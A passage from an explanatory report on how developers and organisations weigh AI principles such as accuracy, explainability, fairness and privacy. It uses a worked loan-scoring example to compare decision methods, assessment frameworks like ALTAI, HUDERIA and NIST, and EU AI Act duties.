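Among those who did discuss fairness, some took it to mean training a model on data from diverse groups, and others took it to mean removing details that identify people. One thought that those who bear the burdens of a system should also get its benefits. These different meanings can lead to different designs. A medical researcher might study a single ethnic group to detect a faint signal more easily, which helps to build a working system but leaves other groups out of the data.

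The developers also disagreed about explanation. One had chosen explainable models that performed slightly worse than black-box ones, because the reasons for their predictions were easier to convey. At the first meeting, that project's intended users had asked what the model's risk scores were based on, not how accurate they were. Another developer wanted explanations only until it was clear that a system worked most of the time. The interviews therefore do not support the idea that developers always put accuracy first.

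*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), a survey comparing practitioners with the public, gives a similar impression. The survey covered 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online workers of the kind who label data for AI, and 175 AI practitioners. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values, rated some of them in particular uses of AI, and said which should come first when two conflicted.

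Practitioners rated the values as less important overall than the public did, but chose fairness more often. The public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. Participants disagreed most about how to weigh fairness against performance. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other groups did. Liberal-leaning people were more likely than others to put fairness first, but people who had experienced discrimination were not. An organisation therefore has to ask people about their priorities rather than infer them from their experience of discrimination.

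The survey did not include a conflict between explanation and accuracy, so it does not show how practitioners would have voted in the citizens' juries. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that the survey's format revealed little about why people preferred some values to others. Practitioners may also have learned from their training or employers that fairness is the expected answer.

Published research gives a different picture of what the field values. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes an analysis of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, drawn from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read over 3,500 sentences to identify the qualities for which authors praised their own work. Performance was the most common, appearing in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022).

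Practitioners can sincerely rank fairness highly in a survey and still write mainly about performance, because they write papers to win reviewers' approval. The papers show what researchers thought would earn that approval, but not what they would give up for it. The analysis is also too old to show how much attention explanation gets now. But the emphasis on performance can sustain itself, because when researchers compete on performance in influential papers, later researchers need better scores to get noticed.

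### How incentives favour different measures

Other groups, like researchers, work towards the measures by which others judge them. Developers need data, so the trust of the people who supply it can matter more than the actual privacy risk. One CSIRO scientist told Sanderson and colleagues that it made no difference whether data providers' concerns were correct, because without the providers' trust there would be no collaboration. A software company may protect its commercial secrets by refusing to explain its model to a bank, even though the bank needs the explanation to satisfy its regulator.

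Incentives also differ within an organisation. A participant in the finance study said that investigators of financial crime had to clear each case within one to three days. An explanation that takes an hour to read slows them down, but the compliance department, which needs a complete record for auditors, may not notice the delay. Developers may also stop following a system's results once they hand it over. One CSIRO participant said that whether the system worked in ten years' time was outside the developers' control.

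Governments often report speed, which is easy to count. Dong and colleagues quote a report in which Australia's welfare agency, Services Australia, said it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that would normally take two and a half years. Such a total counts a wrongly refused claim the same as a correct decision, even though the claimant loses money and may have to spend weeks correcting the mistake.

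The imaginary lender could meet all its targets and still leave applicants without a useful explanation. Its engineers might reduce the error rate from 18% to 17%, its compliance staff might complete a technical file for every model, and its call centre might cut the average complaint call from six minutes to four by reading out a standard sentence. None of these targets measures whether refused applicants understand the decision. The lender could test this by asking a sample of them what they think they would have to change to be approved, then running the model with those changes.

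## Methods for weighing principles in a particular use

An organisation has to choose a system even when the people affected rank the principles differently. Sanderson and colleagues (2024) compared five methods developers could use to make this choice and concluded that none is likely to suit every organisation or system. The methods need different information and can lead to different choices, as an invented example shows.

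A bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. Its developers use the same records to build a points-based scorecard, an additive model with a curve of points for each variable, and a black-box model of boosted trees, such as XGBoost. They measure accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Staff also rate how explainable each model is from 0 to 1.

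| Model | AUC | Pairs of borrowers ranked correctly, per 1,000 | Explainability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.76 | 760 | 1.0 |
| Additive model | 0.785 | 785 | 0.8 |
| Boosted trees | 0.80 | 800 | 0.3 |

### Letting one principle dominate

The simplest method is to decide which principle matters most and choose the option that does best on it. Developers need only a reason for putting one principle first, such as cost, a legal requirement or users' preferences. The bank would choose the boosted trees if it put accuracy first and the scorecard if it put explainability first. This method rules out the additive model, which is best at neither, even though it provides more than half of the trees' gain in AUC over the scorecard and loses much less explainability than the trees do.

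Sanderson and colleagues object that this winner-takes-all approach leaves no room for balance and does not thoroughly examine risks and benefits. They link it to "ethics washing", in which an organisation makes a minimal effort to address ethical problems. The method can still be reasonable when nearly everyone agrees on the priority, as the citizens' juries did about strokes.

### Infringing a principle and adding safeguards

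Another method starts from a harm that the organisation wants to prevent. Developers estimate how likely the harm is and how much loss it would cause, and combine the two into a level of risk. They then look for a measure that would lower the risk, and record how far it would infringe another principle. Finally, they add safeguards to make up for the infringement. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of a system that checks the identity of a bank's customers. Using face images makes the system harder to fool but reduces privacy, so the bank stores the images more securely and follows data protection law.

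For the loan decision, the harm might be lending to people who cannot repay. Suppose the team rates this risk as high with the scorecard and moderate with the boosted trees, but considers the trees' loss of explainability significant. It could choose the trees and, as safeguards, tell each refused applicant what change would have led to approval and let applicants ask for a human review.

The team may overlook a harm, misjudge its likelihood or lack the expertise to estimate it. The safeguards may also fail to make up for the infringement. Sanderson and colleagues add that developers apply this method late in the design process, so they may treat ethical principles as extras.

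The outcome can also depend on which harm the team starts with. If it had started with people being refused without learning why, the scorecard would have been the measure that reduced the risk, and accuracy the principle it infringed. Broad labels are also a problem, because the additive model might bring the risk of bad loans down to "moderate" too, with a smaller infringement, but the team will find this out only if it compares that model as well.

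### Mapping design options to principles

Developers can compare more options by drawing a map of how each one affects the relevant principles. This method comes from requirements engineering, the practice of working out what a system has to do and how well. Developers list the principles and the possible types of model and data, then link each type to the principles it affects. They mark each effect as positive or negative and estimate its size where possible.

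In Sanderson and colleagues' map for the identity check, a deep neural network is 5% more accurate than an older statistical model but less explainable. Using face images as well as speech adds 10% to accuracy but reduces privacy. They adapted the format from *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023), which used it for a system that recommends cultural news. That map also included sustainability, because larger models use more energy. Where effects are hard to measure, Maalej and colleagues suggest structured estimation within the team, or surveys and votes among users.

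A map can reveal options that a comparison of models would miss. Suppose that adding records of rent payments would raise the scorecard's AUC from 0.76 to 0.78. The scorecard would then be within 0.005 of the additive model without losing any explainability, but the bank would hold more personal data, so the trade-off would be between accuracy and privacy instead of accuracy and explainability.

Large maps are hard to read. A map of three types of model, four types of data and six principles could need up to 42 links. The estimates may also be wrong in practice. Maalej and colleagues describe a Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease that became less accurate in Thai hospitals, where about 20% of the images fell below the quality assumed in training. Even an accurate map shows only the gains and losses from each option, so the bank still has to choose between them.

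### Weighted scoring

Weighted scoring does produce a choice. Developers score each option on every characteristic they care about, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The weights sum to one. They can be equal or reflect the organisation's priorities. For the bank, if w is the weight on accuracy, the total is:

total = w × accuracy score + (1 − w) × explainability score

The bank first has to put AUC on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it considers a model with an AUC of 0.70 or less useless, so it sets 0.70 to 0 and 0.80 to 1. The accuracy scores are then 0.60 for the scorecard, 0.85 for the additive model and 1.00 for the boosted trees, which gives these totals:

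- Scorecard: 0.60w + 1.0(1 − w) = 1 − 0.40w
- Additive model: 0.85w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 + 0.05w
- Boosted trees: 1.00w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.70w

The scorecard has the highest total when w, the weight on accuracy, is below 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. The additive model has the highest total from there up to 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, and the boosted trees do above that. If the bank chooses a weight of 0.6, the totals are 0.76 for the scorecard, 0.83 for the additive model and 0.72 for the trees, so it adopts the additive model.

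Suppose the accuracy scale instead runs from the worst available model to the best, because none of the three has an AUC near 0.70. The accuracy scores become 0, 0.625 and 1, and the switching points fall to 0.24 and 0.57. At the same weight of 0.6, the totals are 0.40, 0.695 and 0.72, so the boosted trees now have the highest total, even though the models, their explainability scores and the weight have not changed.

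A third colleague might prefer the whole range from guessing to perfect ranking, and the scorecard would then win:

| AUC values set to 0 and 1 | Weights at which the additive model wins | Winner at a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.77 | Additive model |
| 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.24 to 0.57 | Boosted trees |
| 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.94 | Scorecard |

The choice changes because a weight has meaning only relative to its scale. A weight of 0.6 on accuracy leaves 0.4 for explainability, so the full accuracy scale is worth 1.5 times the full explainability scale. If the accuracy scale covers 0.04 of AUC instead of 0.10, the same value is spread over a smaller range, and each hundredth of AUC counts for 2.5 times as much. Readers told only that accuracy got 60% of the weight therefore cannot work out how much explainability the bank would give up for a given gain in accuracy.

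### Choosing weights that fit the scale

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes the same problem for someone choosing between cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price 70% of the weight, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. If each quality is scored from the worst of the three cars to the best, the $200 difference in price spans the whole price scale. The cheapest car then scores 7.0 out of 10 and the most expensive 3.0, even though price is the cheapest car's only advantage.

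The remedy is to reduce a weight in proportion when its scale covers a smaller range. The bank's accuracy scale shrinks from 0.10 of AUC to 0.04, so the bank should multiply the accuracy weight of 0.6 by 0.4, which gives 0.24, and leave the explainability weight at 0.4. Dividing both weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again, gives 0.375 for accuracy and 0.625 for explainability. With those weights, the additive model wins on the new scale too.

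People tend to adjust their weights too little when the range of a quality changes. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), people who directly rated the importance of each quality ignored its range. People who compared specific gains and losses adjusted for the range, but not enough. If the bank had started with a weight of 0.7, the correct weight on the narrower scale would have been 0.48. Adjusting only halfway, to 0.59, would still have switched the choice to the boosted trees.

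The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, says that criteria must not be weighted by importance alone. Safety matters greatly to someone buying a family car, but it should get little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. The guidance recommends swing weighting, in which participants compare how much the difference between the best and worst options matters on each criterion. It rejects plain scoring and weighting for "lack of transparency and objectivity". Swing weighting is only for narrowing a long list, and officials must then compare the shortlisted options by their costs and benefits or their cost-effectiveness.

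Monat prefers to keep importance weights and measure each quality on a fixed scale, from the worst value the decision-maker can imagine to the best. The scale then doesn't change with the available options. But the bank's staff could reasonably disagree about whether the scale for AUC should run from 0.70 to 0.80 or from 0.50 to 1.00, and the choice would change the winner.

The bank can avoid choosing a scale for AUC by stating directly how much explainability it would give up for a given gain in AUC. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much an organisation must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. Moving from the scorecard to the additive model gains 0.025 of AUC and loses 0.2 of explainability. Moving from the additive model to the boosted trees gains another 0.015 and loses another 0.5. The scorecard is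 best if the bank values 0.01 of AUC at less than 0.08 of explainability, and the trees are best if it values 0.01 of AUC at more than 0.33. Between those values, the additive model is best. These limits are the same for all three AUC scales.

The explainability scores still need a clear meaning. The bank could replace its staff's judgements with the share of refused applicants who can correctly say what they would have to change to be approved. If the results matched the scores in the example, the trees would rank 15 more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly than the additive model, but would leave 50 more of every 100 refused applicants unable to say what they should change. People can argue about that trade-off without knowing about scales or weights.

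### Principlism and its six conditions

Principlism comes from medical ethics. It starts from four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. It applies them to cases by specification and balancing. Specification turns a principle into a more definite rule. For example, justice might become a rule against using ethnicity or gender to decide who gets a resource.

Specifying what a principle requires can settle some conflicts. The boosted trees may comply if the bank's rule requires only a counterfactual explanation, but not if applicants must be able to follow the calculation. Sanderson and colleagues point out that no set of rules will cover every case or remove every conflict.

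When principles still conflict, developers have to balance them, and any decision to override a principle must meet six conditions. Suppose the bank's developers want to choose the boosted trees over the additive model, and so to override explainability in favour of accuracy:

1. They must have a stronger justification for accuracy than for explainability. More accurate predictions could mean fewer loans that people cannot repay and fewer wrongful refusals. The developers would have to show that these benefits outweigh applicants' interest in understanding and contesting decisions.
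2. Overriding explainability must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose. If the test data contain only a few hundred defaults, part of the gain of 0.015 in AUC could be due to chance. The bank should check whether the gain persists among later borrowers and leads to better lending decisions.
3. No morally preferable alternative may exist. The additive model already provides 0.025 of the 0.04 gain in AUC over the scorecard. Better data might provide the rest with less loss of explainability.
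4. The bank must infringe explainability as little as possible. It could limit the number of variables, or use the trees only to approve applications, so that staff make and explain every refusal.
5. It must minimise the harm that results. It could let applicants correct their data and test each suggested change by running the model again.
6. It must treat the people affected impartially. The bank should check whether one group gets most of the gain in accuracy while another gets most of the unexplained refusals.

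On these facts, the boosted trees look hard to justify. The bank would give up a lot of explainability for a small gain that might not last, and it has a good alternative. Weighted scoring can reach the same conclusion, but the conditions also require the bank to look for better options and protect the people who lose out. The fourth condition, for example, could lead the bank to use the trees only for approvals, which was not one of the original three options.

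The conditions are less helpful for choosing between the scorecard and the additive model. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether a gain of 0.025 in AUC is worth a loss of 0.2 in explainability. Sanderson and colleagues suggest three ideas that might justify such a choice:

- Proportionality: the method should suit the problem and interfere with other principles as little as possible.
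- Maximin: the decision should do as much as possible for those who are worst off.
- Utilitarianism: it should produce the greatest total benefit for everyone affected.

These ideas can lead to different choices. Suppose the additive model would prevent 60 wrong decisions a year that the scorecard would make, but leave 400 more refused applicants unable to understand their refusal. A utilitarian team might choose the additive model because a wrong decision can do serious harm, while many of the 400 would never have used the explanation. A team that follows maximin first has to decide who is worst off. It may also choose the additive model if the worst off are people who cannot borrow elsewhere and whom the scorecard would wrongly refuse, but it may choose the scorecard if they are people who cannot challenge a refusal without help.

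*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) raises this problem for principlism in general, and also objects that focusing on many principles neglects other traditions such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. The version Sanderson and colleagues describe partly meets that objection, because it allows ethical theories to justify a decision. But developers must then choose a theory without guidance from the six conditions.

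Principlism may also work less well outside medicine. Doctors have common goals, a long professional history, established ways of interpreting their principles, and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers mostly lack these. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, but a bank and a loan applicant may want different things. The bank's own developers also decide whether the bank's reasons are strong enough.

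### Combining the methods in three steps

Sanderson and colleagues combine the five methods in a three-step framework. Developers identify tensions at the start of design, prioritise or weight the principles, and then justify and document the result.

To identify tensions, the team first describes the context in which the bank will use the system. A map of design options and the 2023 catalogue of interactions between principles can help. Starting early gives the bank more choice. If it knows before training any model that refused applicants will need reasons, it can work on a better additive model or better data. If it finds out only after building the boosted trees, it may feel committed to them and try to add explanations.

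In the second step, the team can use one or more of the five methods. For example, it could score the options and then check the highest-scoring option against the six conditions. In the third step, the team records why it gave one principle more weight than another. It can use the six conditions as an outline for this record, which later projects can learn from.

The bank could follow all three steps of the framework and still end up with any of the three models. The framework even lets one principle dominate, although Sanderson and colleagues call this the least critical option. They did not test the framework on a real project. Its main benefit is to make developers notice a trade-off and give reasons for their choice. Sanderson and colleagues warn that, without organisational policies, such choices can depend on individual developers' knowledge, preferences and biases.

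### Subjective weights

Weights come from people's judgements, so a manager who already prefers the boosted trees could choose weights that favour them. People may also have no exact weights in mind. Danielson writes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, especially when they are uncertain or have many criteria.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the weights and checks whether the same option still wins. The UK guidance gives an example with four criteria, in which one weight rises from 50% to 60% and two others fall by five percentage points each. The second-placed option then wins by 83 points to 82.5. The guidance suggests more discussion when the result is this close.

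When the AUC scale runs from 0.70 to 0.80, the additive model scores highest at every accuracy weight between 0.44 and 0.77. Managers who favour different weights between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore do not have to settle their disagreement. Even if they agree only that accuracy deserves more than half the weight on that scale, they can rule out the scorecard.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) extends this by drawing many sets of weights at random and choosing the model that wins most often. Users can make the draws favour qualities they care about and say how confident they are. Steinle applied the method to two sets of published test results for language models, and it identified a single winner in each.

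Even with random weights, the ranking depends on the scales. If the bank draws weights evenly between 0 and 1 and the AUC scale runs from 0.70 to 0.80, the scorecard ranks first in 44% of draws and the boosted trees in 23%. If the scale runs from 0.76 to 0.80, the trees rank first in 43% of draws and the scorecard in 24%. A sensitivity analysis should therefore vary the scales and scores as well as the weights.

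### Values without a common scale

Some critics doubt that one number can combine such different values. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to put a precise number on how egalitarian a system is. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, say that a genuine trade-off involves a hard choice, in which each option is better in some relevant way. They leave open whether such choices are hard because people lack information, because the values have no common measure, or because the options are "on a par", meaning comparable but neither better, worse nor exactly equal.

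Slightly improving one option can help show whether the options can be compared on a common scale. Suppose the bank's managers cannot decide between the additive model and the boosted trees. If they considered the two exactly equal, raising the trees' AUC by 0.001 should make them choose the trees. If they remain undecided, either they do not know their own preferences precisely or the two models are not exactly equal on a single scale. A weighted total would hide this uncertainty because one model would always score higher.

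Grote and Buchholz argue that some conflicts between accuracy and interpretability require no moral weighing. If developers specify a system's setting and purpose well enough, they may find a model that satisfies both demands, or one that is clearly better for gaining knowledge. This is plausible for a scientist who needs an interpretable model to understand what causes a disease. It is less convincing for the bank, because deciding whether the system should only predict defaults or also give applicants reasons they can use already involves moral values.

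A Pareto frontier allows a comparison without a common scale. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the bank also had a decision tree with an AUC of 0.75 and an explainability score of 0.9. The scorecard is better on both, so the bank can drop the tree without choosing any weights. But the bank's original three models are all on the frontier, so this method doesn't help the bank choose among them. In Steinle's tests, keeping only the models on the frontier removed at most 48% of the candidates.

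Steinle also found that about half of the models on the frontier did not win under any of 100 million sets of weights, and concluded that being on the frontier is a poor test of trustworthiness. Another explanation is that weighted totals are biased against some compromises. If the additive model's explainability score were 0.5, it would still be on the frontier, but at every weight either the scorecard or the boosted trees would have a higher total. A bank that wanted a reasonable amount of both qualities could sensibly choose the additive model anyway.

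Minimum thresholds make such a choice possible. The UK guidance removes options that fail a minimum standard before any scoring, so strength on one criterion cannot make up for failure on another. Maalej and colleagues suggest that developers and stakeholders negotiate acceptable levels for each quality. For example, they might require 80% to 89.9% of a system's positive results to be correct in its first release, and at least 90% in the second. If the bank required an AUC of at least 0.77 and an explainability score of at least 0.5, only the additive model would pass.

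Thresholds suit demands that people regard as non-negotiable, such as a legal duty to give reasons. But they make a tiny difference near the limit decisive, and whoever sets them can determine the result. If the bank raised the minimum AUC to 0.79 and dropped the minimum for explainability, only the boosted trees would pass. So it is better to agree on thresholds before anyone knows how the models perform.

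### Whether different assessors agree

Two careful teams may reach opposite answers even when they use the same method. Few studies compare teams choosing between complete systems, but several measure how much assessors agree on the judgements that go into such choices. Many of these studies use kappa or alpha, statistics that correct for agreement by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people agree in 60% of cases and chance would produce 40%, kappa is (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.33.

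Risk estimates can vary widely between raters. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters per harm. The average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.14 for how likely a harm was and 0.09 for how severe it would be. The method of infringing a principle to reduce a risk depends on both judgements.

Experts do not always agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases, and their disagreement was systematic because they had different views of what AI should do. Even the average of their three ratings fell short of good reliability. Averaging can also hide a disagreement about values by treating it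 as random error.

Unclear concepts cause some disagreements. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), pairs of expert reviewers gave the same rating in 44% to 73% of cases, depending on what they were judging, and alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. Some reviewers questioned whether "real-world" social connection should include talking to people online. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner likewise found that unclear legal terms made it harder for practitioners to classify AI systems consistently under the EU's AI Act.

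Assessors seem to agree more when they check something definite. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors who rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3 agreed exactly in 60% of cases and within one level in 96.7%. They disagreed mainly where a document described a control but they could inspect nothing that showed it was in place. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded which social impacts developers and others had evaluated, and how thoroughly. Pairs of volunteers agreed exactly in 85% of cases, with alpha values of 0.75 and 0.83. The studies used different tasks and scales, so they do not prove that factual questions always produce more agreement.

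Small disagreements between assessors can still change a decision. Suppose the bank uses the AUC scale from 0.70 to 0.80 and a weight of 0.6 on accuracy. If a second assessor gives the additive model an explainability score of 0.6 instead of 0.8, its total falls from 0.83 to 0.75, and the bank would choose the scorecard, which has a total of 0.76.

Professional background also affects how people apply the principles. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe eleven training sessions with reviewers, engineers, students and policymakers. Participants read a realistic case, identified its ethical issues and matched each issue to one of seven requirements. Lawyers quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with robustness and safety. Participants might first class an issue under privacy and later move it to well-being. *From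 Values to Frameworks* describes a similar problem among AI practitioners. Many reasoned from the law, company policy or business practice instead of ethical values, and so reached different kinds of answers.

Discussion resolved some disagreements in the training sessions but not others. Prégent and Grinbaum advise trainers to leave the rest open and focus on the quality of each side's arguments. They relied on informal observations and did not measure how often groups came to agree, so it is unclear how much discussion usually helps.

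### Reasons that other people can examine

If careful teams can still disagree, the organisation needs to explain its choice in a way that others can examine and challenge. Political philosophers use the term "public reasons" for considerations that people with different values could accept as relevant. For example, "our customers need to know how to improve their applications" could be a public reason, but "our developers prefer boosted trees" could not. People can accept a reason as relevant and still think another outweighs it.

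An independent body can make it harder for an organisation to judge its own reasons too leniently. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes that, for military uses of AI, an independent ethics board with members from several groups should interpret the principles and turn them into criteria for a system. A bank could use a similar board that included borrowers. The choice of members would matter because people with different backgrounds notice different problems.

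A trade-off is also easier to dispute when it is explained by its consequences. If the bank published only its weights, 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for explainability, a refused applicant would have little to dispute. It could instead say that it rejected a model that ranks 15 more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly, because far fewer refused applicants would have understood what to change. It could also publish the tests behind both comparisons and the alternatives it considered. A consumer group could then argue that the bank tested too few people, and an applicant who was wrongly refused could argue that accuracy should have counted for more.

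## Impact assessments, expert reviews and legal rules

Assessment procedures give organisations steps for finding and recording conflicts between principles, but most are voluntary and let the organisation decide how to resolve those conflicts. A bank that publishes its reasons voluntarily, for example, can stop doing so. Laws more often set a minimum, such as an explanation that a refused applicant can use, and allow any model that meets it.

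### The EU expert group's guidelines and checklist

An independent expert group set up by the European Commission in 2018 wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group listed seven requirements, among them transparency, privacy, fairness and technical robustness, which includes accuracy. It expected conflicts between them, such as between explainability and accuracy. It advised organisations facing a conflict to identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the conflict openly and judge each possible trade-off by the risk it poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should then document the reasons for their decision. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

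Weighted scoring has no such rule, so the option with the highest total wins even when all the options are bad. But the group did not define what makes a trade-off acceptable, so two banks could follow the same steps and disagree about whether to stop.

The group later turned its requirements into questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020). A team, which might include developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff, first assesses the system's effects on fundamental rights and then answers the questions. These include whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences and whether the organisation has told people what level of accuracy to expect.

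The list has only two questions on explainability. The first is whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users, and the second is whether it continuously surveys users to see if they understand. The introduction to these questions goes further and calls for explanations, as far as possible, to everyone a decision affects, whom the list elsewhere calls "subjects" to distinguish them from users. Read literally, the two questions would let a bank answer yes after explaining its boosted trees only to its own loan officers.

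The High-Level Expert Group on AI accepts that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. For black-box models, it suggests other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can trace and being open about what the system can do. It also says that the need for explainability depends on the context and on how severely an error could affect people. Severe errors also make accuracy more important, so this guidance does not help an organisation choose between explainability and accuracy.

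ALTAI's accountability section includes a question about whether the organisation has a process for documenting conflicts and explaining its trade-off decisions. Answering no has no consequences, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, which accompanies the online version, only the user can see the results, so a refused applicant cannot find out from ALTAI whether the bank considered a clearer model.

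### An expert review of a heart-disease device

The computer scientist Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed Z-Inspection, a process in which outside experts assess an AI system. First, the experts check for conflicts of interest and agree on what the review will cover. Then they work through scenarios of how people will use the system, look for ethical issues and tensions, and match these to the EU group's requirements. Finally, they make recommendations.

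Brusseau (2020), in *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation*, describes the ethical part of a review that Zicari organised. The team reviewed a device that analysed electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of approaching coronary disease. The device's German manufacturer invited the review but had no member on the team. Meetings usually involved eight to twelve philosophers, engineers and doctors.

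Doctors on the team described problems they expected in practice, such as false alarms that lead to needless tests for healthy people. The philosophers considered what each of the EU group's requirements would mean for this device. This led them to examine the training data, which came from a limited area and did not always include patients' sex or race, so the device might work less well for some groups.

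Trying the device also helped because it made the team wonder how patients would respond to a result shown only as green or red. Someone with a red result might give up exercise over a risk that was real but far from certain.

As in the Nuffield Foundation study, the team separated tensions that more data, money or time could remove from those that could not be removed. For example, deleting each patient's recording after the analysis would protect privacy, but keeping it would help the manufacturer make the device more accurate. Anonymising the recordings might remove this tension.

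The team did not reach agreement through discussion alone. It changed its set of principles several times, and each time it had to describe the same problems again. For example, it first classed the extra public spending that easy testing could cause as a question of doing good, and later as one of justice. Finally, each member filled in a form that matched every issue to a principle, a requirement and a tension. Brusseau wrote that the black-box algorithm made it harder to say who was accountable for a diagnosis, and classed this as a tension between accuracy and explainability. The forms made it easy to compare answers and agree, though Brusseau concedes that they lost some nuance.

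The form identified the conflict but did not specify how much accuracy the manufacturer should give up for a clearer algorithm. Brusseau did not expect it to, and thinks such a review is most valuable for making a company face questions with no final answer. The manufacturer could still keep its algorithm unchanged.

### HUDERIA, ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors analyse an AI system's context to decide how closely to examine the system. They also consult the people it may affect, assess the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. For each harm, they consider how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is.

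These questions can clarify a conflict without settling it. Suppose the bank would wrongly refuse fewer people using its boosted trees than using its scorecard, but could not give them clear reasons. Fewer people would be harmed, but the harm would be harder to reverse, because applicants who do not know why they were refused cannot correct a mistake in the decision. HUDERIA has no formula for weighing these effects against each other.

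ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is an international standard that provides guidance, not requirements, for assessing the impact of AI systems. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, which uses need closer scrutiny and who should approve the result. The written record describes the system's purpose, data and model, the people it affects, and its foreseeable benefits and harms. The bank could list better predictions as a benefit and poorer explanations as a harm, but the person who approves the assessment would still have to decide which mattered more.

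NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible and what the organisation's policies are.
- Map: describe the context, including the system's purpose and the people it affects.
- Measure: test the system for accuracy, explainability and other qualities.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and whether to go ahead at all.

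NIST says organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST says the right way to resolve it depends on the values at stake in the context. The organisation should resolve it openly and be able to justify the result.

None of these procedures is legally binding in itself, and they differ in whether they call for a reasoned choice or mainly for a record:

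| Procedure | Who assesses | What happens when principles conflict |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2019) | The organisation | It gives reasons for its choice, and stops if no trade-off is acceptable |
| NIST framework | The organisation | It makes a choice that it can justify, by any method |
| ALTAI | The organisation | It answers whether it documents conflicts and explains its choices |
| Z-Inspection | Outside experts | They describe the conflict and make recommendations; the company chooses |
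| HUDERIA | The organisation, after consulting people affected | It records how serious each harm is and plans how to reduce it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation | It records benefits and harms, and someone approves the result |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding and places most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and many that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The provider has to meet three requirements that bear directly on accuracy and understandability:

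- Transparency: deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately.
- Accuracy: the level must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and the instructions must state it.
- Human oversight: the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy and does not require an interpretable model. Under its article on risk management, providers must consider how the Act's requirements affect each other and find an appropriate balance in meeting them. Providers therefore make the trade-off, though authorities can inspect their documents.

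Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They do not have to compare the system with a more understandable one, so a bank could complete the assessment for its boosted trees without mentioning the additive model.

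Lawmakers did much of the weighing themselves in the conflict between fairness and privacy. A bank cannot easily check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new article that lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it. These legal conditions resemble the principlist conditions for overriding a principle.

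### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards that providers need were late and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The main dates are now:

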